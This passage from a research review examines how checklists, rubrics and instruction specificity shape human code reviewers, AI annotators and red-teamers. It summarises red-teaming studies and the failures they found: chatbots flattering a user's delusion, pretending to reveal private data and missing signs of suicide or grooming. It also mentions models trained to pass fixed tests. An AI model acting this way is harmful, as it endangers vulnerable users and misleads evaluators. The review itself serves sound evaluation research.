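Some reviewers lacked the knowledge to use a checklist item properly. One had considered the password algorithm, MD5, and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". Asking whether an algorithm is secure doesn't help a reviewer who wrongly believes it is. A short explanation of why MD5 is unsafe might have helped more than another question.

Others didn't need the checklist. In fifteen comments, participants who found the outdated algorithm said they already knew about this vulnerability. A few read the checklist only after finishing their review, or didn't consider it at all. But some benefited, including one who went back to the error log after reading the relevant item and then saw the private information. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it was helpful.

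#### No clear benefit, and no test of harm

The estimates in Braz and colleagues' statistical model are too imprecise to show that the checklists were useless. For the logging flaw, they are compatible with the 22-item list cutting the odds of detection by more than half or nearly quadrupling them. Only a much larger experiment could rule out a useful improvement or a modest loss.

The study also can't show whether checklists crowd out attention to other faults. Both checklists covered both planted flaws, and the researchers had revised the code to remove other problems, so a reviewer who looked only for listed faults would have had no others to miss. The researchers could have tested for this by planting a third security flaw that neither list covered and comparing how often the second, third and fourth groups found it.

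The security instructions may have led reviewers to pay less attention to other aspects of the code, such as its structure and readability. Several reviewers who received no instructions said they had missed the flaws because they were focusing on these other aspects. Braz and colleagues couldn't detect such a shift in attention because they measured only whether reviewers found the two flaws. They also didn't report how often reviewers raised false alarms about sound code.

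Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment completed every step, and the researchers excluded 15 of these. If the checklists drove away impatient reviewers, those who remained may have been unusually careful, which would make the checklists seem more effective than they were.

Braz and colleagues report that earlier studies of checklists in software review had mixed results. In one experiment, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students without one. Other experiments, including two on documents that set out what a program should do, found no significant difference. The evidence suggests that a company should first try telling its reviewers plainly what kind of failure it cares about, though it doesn't make a strong case against checklists.

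### Clinical assessment

The radiologists in Williams and colleagues' study seemed to benefit much more from a checklist than the developers did, rarely missing the breast mass when the list named it. But their checklist gave them specific items to answer and, at the same time, made clear that abnormalities outside the lungs mattered.

Braz and colleagues' results suggest that being told to look for abnormalities, rather than being told which ones, could account for much of the improvement. Radiologists already know what a breast mass looks like, just as many developers know that MD5 is unsafe, so radiologists told to report anything abnormal in the chest might have done nearly as well as those with the list. Williams and colleagues didn't test a group with that general instruction, so their experiments can't show whether it would have been enough.

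A general instruction isn't always enough. In the visual search experiments, people already knew that the vague categories counted but still missed them until they had to answer "yes" or "no" for every target. The developers without instructions, by contrast, hadn't been told that the researchers cared about security. Telling reviewers that a kind of failure matters should help most when they don't know it, and asking them to confirm each item should help most when they know it but stop looking too soon.

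An examiner who watches a trainee question a patient can tick off each expected step or give an overall rating. A checklist makes the mark easy to explain, but it can reward thoroughness over skill. Suppose one trainee reaches the right diagnosis after four well-chosen questions, and another asks all twenty on the list without seeing what the answers mean. The second trainee would get the higher score. An AI model could likewise do well on a rubric by mentioning every expected point without identifying which one matters to the user.

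The examiner also sees each part of the consultation only once. If she must rate many qualities at once, she may still be writing about one when the trainee shows another. A rater can reread an AI reply, so a long rubric need not make her miss things this way unless she is short of time. Someone supervising an AI agent while it works is closer to the examiner's position.

Unlike either of these, surgical safety checklists ask a team to confirm known steps, such as checking the patient's identity before an operation. If someone has forgotten a step, the list can prompt the team to do it right away. A drop in deaths after a hospital introduced such a list would be a good reason to keep it, but it wouldn't show whether the team had become better or worse at noticing problems the list didn't cover.

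### Where lists help

Lists have also helped auditors with some tasks. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite an experiment by Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in which auditors with a questionnaire found more weaknesses in a company's internal controls, its procedures for preventing errors and fraud. They also cite Bonner and colleagues (1996), who found that a checklist improved auditors' estimates of probabilities by helping them recall what they knew.

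Checklists seem to be more reliable for questions about internal controls than for questions about fraud risk. A question about controls, such as whether two people must approve a large payment, often has a definite answer, which an auditor who thinks to ask can usually find out. To judge fraud risk, the auditor must weigh many signs, some of which an honest company would also show. For AI review, this favours items such as whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine over a tally of vague warning signs that somebody must turn into an overall verdict.

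It also matters whether the checklist covers the same thing as the final decision. The disclosure checklist made auditors more lenient about a question it didn't cover, whereas the internal-control questionnaire covered the weaknesses that auditors were supposed to find. An annotator who only records whether a reply meets each criterion makes no decision beyond the checklist, but a release reviewer must use the completed checks to reach a decision about the whole model.

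Finally, a list becomes less useful when people can adapt to it. An auditor's questionnaire is less useful against a dishonest manager, who may work around it, than for finding a missing approval step. Similarly, a user may learn which phrases a chatbot's reviewers look for, or a developer may train a model until it passes a fixed set of tests. The listed failures then become rarer, but the system doesn't necessarily become safer, and more of the remaining danger comes from failures that aren't on the list.

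## Studies of annotators working under detailed guidelines

Text annotators do almost the same work as the rater of the radio reply. They read something, compare it with written guidelines and record a label. Studies of annotation should therefore apply to AI review more directly than studies of auditors or radiologists do. But researchers have mostly measured whether annotators agree with each other, which is much easier than measuring whether they are right or whether they notice faults the guidelines don't cover.

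### From loose guidance to long rubrics

Early projects left a lot to raters' judgment. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, then trained a model on their choices. The researchers gave raters a list of six qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, with the more important ones first. They said there were no "hard and fast rules" for weighing one quality against another, and that raters would learn how to do it through practice and feedback.

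Raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. The procedure resembles Nartker and colleagues' proposal to collect an open impression before revealing the specific targets.

Raters had even more freedom in Bai and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, largely using their own idea of what "helpful" and "honest" meant. They agreed with researchers at Anthropic, which built the model, only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

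The crowdworkers also often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, though they could have discovered this with one click. Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful, but hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. A criterion that required them to open every link would probably have helped.

By 2025, several benchmarks used long rubrics that experts had written for each task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that OpenAI enlisted 262 physicians for HealthBench. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 legal and financial tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, settled on about 30 criteria per case after a pilot. Shorter lists left out core content, while longer ones spread the evaluation across minor details.

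### How an expert rubric works

In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe a rubric from its creation to its use. They recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and asked them for tasks they might give a junior colleague. One task was to write an investment memo on how an international vaccination fund raises money on capital markets.

The professional who set a task then wrote about 15 to 60 criteria for it, with a reason for each and a rating of its importance. One criterion was that the memo should say breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Reviewers with experience in the same field asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. Finally, the professional marked three models' answers "yes" or "no" on every criterion, with a short justification. The process took 10 to 20 hours per task, and nobody was allowed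 to use a language model to help.

A model then applies the rubric to new answers. It decides whether one answer meets one criterion, without seeing the original task. Wang and colleagues left the task out because each criterion should make sense by itself and the extra text might confuse the model. This rules out an open search for problems the rubric doesn't list. A model that never sees the man's message about coded radio signals is unlikely to recognise that praising his gift is dangerous, unless an expert has written a criterion about it.

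In PRBench, experts weighted each criterion from −10 to +10 points, with negative points for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A similar rubric for the radio reply might award 6 points for accuracy and 3 for tone, and subtract 9 for encouraging a delusion. The reply would then score zero instead of full marks, but only because the rubric's writer had anticipated that a reply might encourage a delusion.

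Akyürek and colleagues told their experts that the criteria should together cover every aspect of a perfect answer. As a final check, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9%. This is good evidence that the listed criteria were sound, but much weaker evidence that the lists were complete, because someone can agree with every criterion on a list without considering what is missing.

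Experts can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In PRBench, the kappa between two experts was 0.59. For ProfBench, additional annotators repeated 1,127 of the judgments, and kappa was 0.91. The two projects used different forms of kappa and different tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. ProfBench's criteria may also be easier to apply, since many only require the answer to state a particular fact.

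### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether disagreement between annotators is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, which suits a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech. In prescriptive annotation, which most AI rubrics call for, everyone applies the one view set out in the guidelines. This suits a social media company enforcing its content policy.

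In one study, researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition.

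| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The correction for chance explains why kappa is so much lower than the raw percentage:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Most people gave most posts the same label, so the group that gave personal opinions would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Its actual agreement of 73.9% was only slightly higher.

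The short definition did not improve agreement, so the improvement seems to have come from the detail in the guidelines. But the experiment measured only agreement. It had no independent standard of accuracy, and annotators could not report problems other than hatefulness.

Röttger and colleagues point out that disagreement between annotators has different causes under the two approaches. Under descriptive annotation, annotators may disagree because their beliefs really differ or because someone was careless, and researchers can't easily tell which. Under prescriptive annotation, they disagree because someone has misapplied the guidelines or because the guidelines are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues also expect every set of guidelines to have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgment.

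Prescriptive annotation can reveal failures that the rubric doesn't list, as long as somebody investigates disagreements before trying to eliminate them. Suppose nine raters give the radio reply full marks and one marks it down. If her manager assumes she misapplied the rubric and corrects her, she will probably give the next such reply full marks. A manager who suspects a gap in the rubric will instead ask what she saw, and may add a criterion.

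### How raters can agree and still miss the same fault

Suppose two raters each read 100 replies, of which twenty contain a factual error and ten others flatter a delusion. If both raters flag exactly the twenty errors, they agree on every reply and kappa is 1, although both have missed all the flattery. If one of them also flags five of the ten flattering replies, the pair catches more faults but looks less reliable, because agreement falls to 95% and kappa to 0.86.

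Majority votes can hide discoveries in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Voting cancels out individual mistakes when most raters are right. But if each rater independently has a 30% chance of noticing the flattery, a majority of three will notice it only 22% of the time, while at least one will notice it 66% of the time.

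Acting on every lone objection would also increase false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 10% of sound replies, at least one of three will flag 27% of them, whereas a majority will flag 3%. A company could reasonably decide the listed criteria by majority vote and have someone review lone objections to anything else.

Removing the raters who disagree most doesn't necessarily improve the data either. When Stiennon and colleagues left out raters with poor agreement, their model for predicting people's preferences did not become more accurate. This may only be because the model had less data to learn from, since filtering the data in other ways generally made the model worse. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low agreement score as proof of bad work.

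The same researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, but about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Discussion could have raised agreement because people pointed out things that others had missed or because they settled on a common convention, and the percentages would look the same either way.

Raters may also agree more when they have less information. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used two AI models to classify chatbot conversations by whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had shown any sign of it. In one version, the models received only a report of which of 63 predefined signals, such as user frustration, were present.

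| What the two models saw | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The report on signals | 94% | 0.84 |
| The report and the conversation | 91% | 0.77 |
| The conversation | 86% | 0.62 |

Potts and Sudhof used the report alone because it gave the highest agreement, but neither model could then detect anything the report left out. Some of the extra disagreement among models that read the conversation may have been noise, and some may have come from real failures that no signal covered. Agreement rates can't distinguish between the two. A company that gives its human reviewers a summary of a long conversation instead of the full text takes a similar risk.

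### Scoring the whole or scoring the parts

People often agree no more closely on small, concrete questions than on overall quality. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers in medicine and economics. They agreed more closely on overall scores than on individual criteria, where agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for only 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics. Disagreements about individual criteria can cancel out in a total, so two people may give the same score for different reasons. The paper also notes that a rater who was more accurate than the others would lower agreement.

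The most direct comparison of overall scoring with part-by-part checking comes from ratings that Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. Three experts had judged how well five AI answers followed each of 50 instructions. They gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and also marked "yes" or "no" for whether it followed each part of the instruction.

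Huynh and colleagues checked whether the two methods ranked the answers in the same order. The correlation was 0.53 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, this would mean that the methods put about 77% of pairs of answers in the same order. For student essays, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.68, but those overall and item-by-item ratings came from different people using slightly different criteria.

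The experts' overall scores may have differed from their item scores because some parts of an instruction mattered more than others, while the item total counted them equally. The experts may also have noticed something that none of the items covered. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure accuracy or whether the experts found faults that weren't listed.

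If the overall scores did reflect faults outside the list, a company that switched entirely to item scores would lose that information. It could instead collect both and examine the cases where they conflict. For example, an answer that passes every item but gets a low overall score may have an unlisted fault. The form Stiennon and colleagues used for scoring individual summaries would allow this comparison. It had separate scales for coherence, accuracy and coverage, followed by an overall score that could reflect anything else the rater thought important.

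### When a model applies the rubric

Huynh and colleagues also edited the rubrics, but they gave the edited versions only to two older AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and compared the results with existing human ratings. Adding examples and context generally brought GPT-4o's essay scores closer to those of human raters. For instance, the correlation between their scores for word choice rose from 0.44 to 0.55.

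Asking the model each yes/no question separately also helped. When GPT-4o received all the questions about an answer at once, it leaned heavily towards "yes", and its correlation with the experts was only 0.17. Separate questions raised this to 0.46, though a single overall score correlated better still, at 0.54. These results can help people write rubrics for models, but they can't show how people would respond to the same edits.

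Resentment and boredom presumably don't affect a model's ratings, so studies of automated raters can help isolate the effect of a rubric's content. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three of Anthropic's Claude models judged reports, some of which had missed a finding. When the models gave free-form verdicts under instructions that didn't mention completeness, they passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of those with a missed finding.

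A longer checklist did not reliably help. On another dataset, lengthening a generic list from 3 checks to 10 raised the share of faulty answers caught by at most 4 percentage points and lowered the share of sound answers that passed by 36 points. Unlike most studies of rubrics, this one measured both kinds of error. The results suggest that, at least for these models, a few well-chosen checks work better than either a verdict with no checks or a long generic list.

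Detailed criteria often increase agreement between models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which yes/no questions raised average agreement among twelve models by 0.45. But the review warns against taking raw agreement as evidence that the models are trustworthy, because they may favor answers for their position or format.

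Agreement with human experts is a better test. *RubricsTree* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating AI health advice, reports that an automated rater's agreement with experts rose from 0.29 to 0.88 when the rater used yes/no criteria instead of general principles.

Clearer wording doesn't always have this benefit. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges most often disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead generated many possible lines of reasoning about each item, kept those that led to the score a person had given, and used them to rewrite the guidelines. The new guidelines improved models' agreement both with one another and with people.

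The difference may be that Zhang and colleagues started from human judgments, whereas the other method used no human labels. If the same holds for human raters, a company should base its guideline revisions on cases that careful people have already judged, not only on cases where raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their rewritten guidelines might also make human raters more consistent, but they didn't test this.

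### How developers pay and select raters

Developers sometimes describe the terms on which their raters work, but these accounts come from the employers, not the raters. They also don't measure how those terms affect vigilance, whereas Herz and Zihlmann's experiment measured how picture coders' terms of work affected their care and accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so a rater lost no pay by stopping to think about something odd. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and held occasional video calls, and raters could record concerns on the website about a question.

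However, the researchers kept only trainees who worked quickly enough and agreed with them often enough, and they later dismissed the lowest performers. A rater who wants to keep such a job has a reason to give the answer she expects the researchers to give, even if she has noticed something they might have missed.

Bai and colleagues chose their regular crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. They raised the pay for some work after crowdworkers pointed out that certain models took longer to respond. Workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster than those on Upwork, a freelancing site, but the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on sites like Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. The two sites may attract different people, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect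 of paying by the hour rather than by the task.

Buyers of ratings also face deadlines. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the first weeks set aside for calibration. If a rater reports a type of failure in the fifth week that the guidelines don't list, the buyer can add it for the last batch, but raters will already have produced most of the labels without being told about it.

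The professionals who worked on ProfBench had much better conditions. Each could contribute at most five tasks, and their hourly pay often exceeded that of full-time jobs in their fields. Their high agreement is therefore a poor guide to how a rater with a few minutes per reply would apply the same rubric.

### The case for detailed guidelines

Detailed guidelines can make raters more accurate as well as more consistent. Huynh and colleagues cite Wu and Quinn (2017), who found that naming the tools to use and giving concrete examples improved accuracy when raters lacked relevant knowledge.

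Guidelines can also make labels depend less on a rater's habits and prejudices. Röttger and colleagues describe research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. Without such instructions, a model could learn these biases from its raters.

Detailed rules also protect raters. People who can lose pay or a job over a disputed label should be able to find out in advance what counts as a good one. Under looser guidance, they have to guess what their employer prefers, and they have little to cite if the employer rejects their work. A company that wants raters to look more widely for problems would therefore do better to keep the rubric and add room for concerns it doesn't list.

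These benefits depend on raters having time to use the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues argue that annotators need enough time per item to look things up, and mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a document that a whistleblower shared in 2021. If a company lengthens its rubric without allowing more time, raters will find it harder to apply the rubric properly, let alone notice problems it doesn't cover.

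### Examples that annotators copy

Worked examples call for more caution than most other parts of guidelines. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly of questions, that crowdworkers had written to test language models. They found the most common word pattern in the sample questions in each dataset's guidelines, then searched for it in the workers' own items. On average, 73% of the samples and about 61% of the workers' items followed the pattern. In one dataset, about 36% of the samples asked for a name in much the same words, as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

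These figures alone don't show that workers copied the examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about an event's duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small test in which 10 graduate students wrote questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples.

| Subject of the questions | Followed the pattern, without examples | Followed the pattern, with examples | Distinct patterns, without examples | Distinct patterns, with examples |
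|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long an event lasts | 38% | 68% | 10 | 4 |
| Whom or what a text refers to | 8% | 32% | 9 | 5 |

The examples made the common patterns more frequent and the questions less varied. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect was large in both tasks.

This kind of narrowing can also be hard to detect. After training on the full datasets, smaller models scored about 7% lower on test questions that didn't follow the pattern than on those that did, and larger models about 3% lower. Most test questions followed the same pattern as the training questions, so the overall scores made the models look better than they were. Similarly, if a company's raters and their auditors learn from the same examples, an audit may not reveal what both groups overlook.

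Adding more examples may not be enough. In five of the datasets, all with relatively many examples, the pattern appeared even more often in what workers wrote than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random selection from a large and varied pool of examples. For a criterion about false beliefs, one rater might see the man with the radio while another sees an investor certain he can't lose.

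Most raters judge text someone else wrote, so they can still notice a fault unlike any of their examples. Red-teamers write their own prompts, so they are much more like the people in this study. If their instructions include three sample attacks, they may spend much of their time on variations of those three.

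## Comparisons of narrow and open red-teaming instructions

Guidelines for annotators affect how they judge text that already exists. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, so their instructions also affect which failures are found. If no red-teamer tries to get a chatbot to encourage a delusion, annotators will have no such reply to rate.

An open brief lets red-teamers decide what counts as harm and where to look for it, while a narrow brief assigns them a particular harm, rule or topic. Researchers can compare the two on coverage (how much of a known range of harms the testers try) or on novelty (whether they find failures that nobody had listed). Testers could try every harm in a taxonomy without finding anything novel.

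### An open brief and its gaps

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues gave 324 American crowdworkers open instructions to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. They suggested a few topics and encouraged creativity, but didn't define harm. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts.

The researchers found small clusters of attempts on less obvious subjects, such as animal abuse and subtle misinformation. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attempts using 20 topic tags, they often chose "Other", which suggests that the testers had tried things the tags didn't cover.

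The crowdworkers' attempts also left large gaps. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to make them write harmful programs. The instructions could have mentioned code, but the researchers wanted to leave room for creativity and wrote that it was "unclear how to strike the right balance". Anthropic's staff, testing the models informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

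The pay scheme and a small group of prolific workers may explain these gaps more than the open brief does. Most crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so working fast raised their hourly pay, and some filled in the same template repeatedly. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so their habits strongly affected the results. A narrow brief with the same pay might have produced equally repetitive attempts at the assigned harm.

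### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) took a much narrower approach in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice", then showed each tester one rule and asked them to make Sparrow break it.

They also compared this approach with more general instructions, using an earlier version of the chatbot. In 538 conversations, testers tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule about harm. In another 540, testers tried to make it say anything harmful, and their instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then checked all the conversations against every rule.

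Testers were more likely to get the model to break a rule when they had been assigned that rule. The difference was particularly clear for financial advice, which testers with the general brief seemed less likely to think of, even though the rule was in their instructions. Similarly, people in the visual search experiments missed fewer of the vague targets when they had to check for each one. A company that wants testers to probe a particular harm should therefore assign it to someone, because listing it may not be enough.

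The general brief did uncover harms that no rule covered. The researchers picked out 36 conversations that someone had judged harmful but didn't clearly break any specific rule. One researcher confirmed that 19 of them showed novel harms. In these conversations, the chatbot pretended to reveal private data, failed to direct suicidal people to a helpline, and didn't warn a user who seemed to be the target of grooming. In the last two cases, as in the radio reply, the chatbot didn't respond to signs that the user was in danger.

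The 19 conversations were about 3% of the 566 that the researchers searched, a slightly larger set than in the main comparison. They don't show that a general brief is better for finding novel harms, because Glaese and colleagues don't report searching the single-rule conversations for them. A tester trying to elicit financial advice might also come across an unexpected harm. The testers with the general brief had the list of rules, so their search wasn't fully open.

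### Instructions assembled from parameters

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 red-teamers still more detailed instructions and collected 8,360 conversations. For each conversation, software assigned a rule to break, how adversarial to be, and a type of use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the software also named a demographic group. The red-teamers chose the topic. They were paid for their time, so they had no incentive to rush.

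The researchers compared these conversations with those from two exercises that had more open instructions, one by Ganguli and colleagues and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. They also included conversations that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged for its bad behavior. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them all into 20 clusters by similarity. The percentages below come from the published counts.

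| Source of conversations | Instructions | In that source's three largest clusters | About gender or race bias, or racism | About advice, software or image analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Open | 52% | 6% | 0.6% |
| DEF CON | Open | 43% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Assigned parameters | 56% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Users' complaints | None | 55% | 4% | 44% |

Weidinger and colleagues say their method improved coverage, but these figures support a more modest conclusion. The conversations were about as concentrated as those from the open exercises, but on subjects the researchers had chosen. Open instructions don't guarantee a broad search. Testers who received them also returned repeatedly to a few subjects, such as malicious use and personal data, which the instructions hadn't singled out as the main targets.

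The structured instructions produced a thorough search of the area they targeted. Attempts were spread fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, except for a few groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. This let them discover that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men, a pattern that didn't appear when they compared races or genders separately. No instruction had described this failure, so testing listed items systematically can reveal failures that aren't on the list.

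The last column of the table suggests a limitation of all three exercises. Advice, software and image analysis made up 44% of the conversations users complained about, but only about 1% of the red-teaming conversations. Many of the complaints may have been about unhelpful rather than harmful answers, and testers using the parameters couldn't upload files, though some users can. Even so, red-teamers can miss much of what goes wrong in ordinary use, whether their instructions are open or narrow.

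This comparison was not an experiment, since the exercises had different testers, models and pay. The software may have grouped some conversations by writing style instead of subject. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when their instructions are so specific. They suggest giving specialists the parameters as a starting point rather than a requirement.

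### Changing only the instructions

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions and their settings varied. These included length, how specifically the instructions named a risk, whether they defined harm or gave examples, the testers' expertise, and the time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Real exercises differ in so many ways at once that it's impossible to tell from their results which difference mattered. Feffer and colleagues later compared instructions under controlled conditions, but with AI models as the testers.

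For the simulation, the researchers took five sets of instructions written for people and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of specificity, producing 45 versions. For harm to autonomy, for example, the broadest versions covered people losing control over their decisions, identity or output. The intermediate versions covered the misuse of intellectual property, and the narrowest added the example of reproducing a long passage from a particular novel.

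The same model wrote 100 attempts for each version, and an automatic procedure refined them. The researchers ran every attempt against five target models, for a total of 22,500 runs, of which 20,812 gave valid results. Another model scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Instructions | All harms | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological |
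|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Without them | 18.7% | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| With examples | 21.7% | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| Broad | 18.3% | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Intermediate | 16.1% | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| Narrow | 17.3% | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The effect of specificity depended on the type of harm. Narrower instructions were less successful for autonomy and physical harm, but the narrowest were the most successful for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific target helps an attacker focus, unless the target is heavily guarded or too narrow. But they used only one subtopic and one example for each kind of harm, and models may be more likely to misuse intellectual property than to help someone cause a death, however specific the instructions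 are.

Length also made a difference. Short and long instructions succeeded 18.0% and 19.2% of the time, compared with 14.9% for those of medium length.

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model did. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed those odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. A company that reports few failures should therefore also report what it told its testers to look for.

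#### Definitions and examples

The researchers didn't assign definitions or examples at random, so the lower success rate with definitions doesn't prove that written criteria hold testers back. Two of the five original sets of instructions had definitions and two had examples, but the sets also differed in length, purpose and intended readers, any of which could have affected the results.

The comparison also may not separate instructions with definitions from those without. Feffer and colleagues classified each version by whether the original instructions contained a definition, but they gave the model a definition of the new harm whenever it rewrote a set of instructions. At least two of the published rewrites include that definition but are counted as having none.

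The researchers repeated the simulation with a stronger model writing the instructions and attempts. When they adjusted for other differences between the five original sets, definitions had no statistically significant effect, and the evidence for examples was borderline. Without this adjustment, both effects were strong, but they could have reflected those other differences.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may trigger a model's safety refusals, while examples give it a pattern to imitate. If so, definitions might hinder human testers less than models, since people can keep a definition in mind without becoming unwilling to continue. But Parmar and colleagues found that people do imitate examples.

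That imitation could make testers more successful but less likely to find anything new. Suppose one red-teamer succeeds in 22 of 100 attempts, always by producing the same failure, and another succeeds in only 14 but finds five different failures. The second has told the company more about its model. The simulation measured success but not novelty, so its results for examples don't conflict with those of Parmar and colleagues.

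The simulation also didn't include a fully open brief, since all 45 versions named a kind of harm. And because it was run on models, it can't show whether detailed instructions discourage people. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

### What employers let red-teamers look for

Professional red-teamers may have less freedom than their instructions suggest. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work for companies, universities and government projects.

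Some of them worked from lists of words. One was on a four-person team at a social media company, where each member monitored different keywords and the team's discussions didn't go beyond them. Another received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any. The radio reply would pass a test like this if it contained none of the listed words, however much it encouraged the man's delusion.

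Ren and colleagues argue that this focus on compliance creates "tunnel vision" because companies look only for harms that regulators or their own managers recognise. An engineer at an online retailer said her company didn't want to be the least compliant in its industry but was content to be the second least. Red-teamers at such a company have little reason to look for a harm that no regulator has named.

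Managers also discouraged some findings without changing the written instructions. Red-teaming usually began after developers had built the system, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One red-teamer said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the team should let the system's defenders win. Another said managers ordered his team to stop its attacks, which had exposed a flaw in the system's basic design. Open instructions would do little to help testers in this position.

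Knowing the system well can narrow a search too. One participant said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults related to its training, which makes them less creative. To encourage originality, a manager at another organisation told testers to avoid strategies already documented online, reasoning that engineers would have fixed the faults they exploit. This may help testers find new faults, but it reduces coverage if some of the old ones remain.

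These interviews show how an employer can limit a search, but not how often this happens or how many failures testers miss as a result. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

### What can be said about human red-teamers

The comparison by Glaese and colleagues is good evidence that people test for a harm more effectively when someone assigns it to them. Little evidence supports the common assumption that people search broadly when no one assigns them a harm. Companies therefore have good reason to assign the harms they already know about, particularly those that testers are unlikely to think of.

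It is still unknown whether these assignments make testers less likely to find unlisted failures, because none of these studies compared how many novel failures human testers found under narrow and open briefs. Researchers could start by searching the 538 single-rule conversations for novel harms, as Glaese and colleagues did with the others. Finding them in about 3% of conversations would be evidence against the idea that a narrow brief stops people from noticing anything else.

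A stronger test would randomly assign red-teamers to narrow or open instructions and count the distinct failures that fall outside both the assigned harms and any existing list. The total number of such failures would be unknown, unlike in an audit where researchers have given the model a hidden objective, but the two groups' counts could still be compared.

A company could use both narrow and open red-teaming instructions. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a taxonomy of harms with open search, because people may find things the taxonomy leaves out. For the open sessions, the company would need to pay testers in a way that doesn't reward repetition, and its managers would need to be willing to hear about expensive problems. Otherwise, testers may search no more widely than if they had been assigned a harm.

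## Experiments with people checking the work of AI agents

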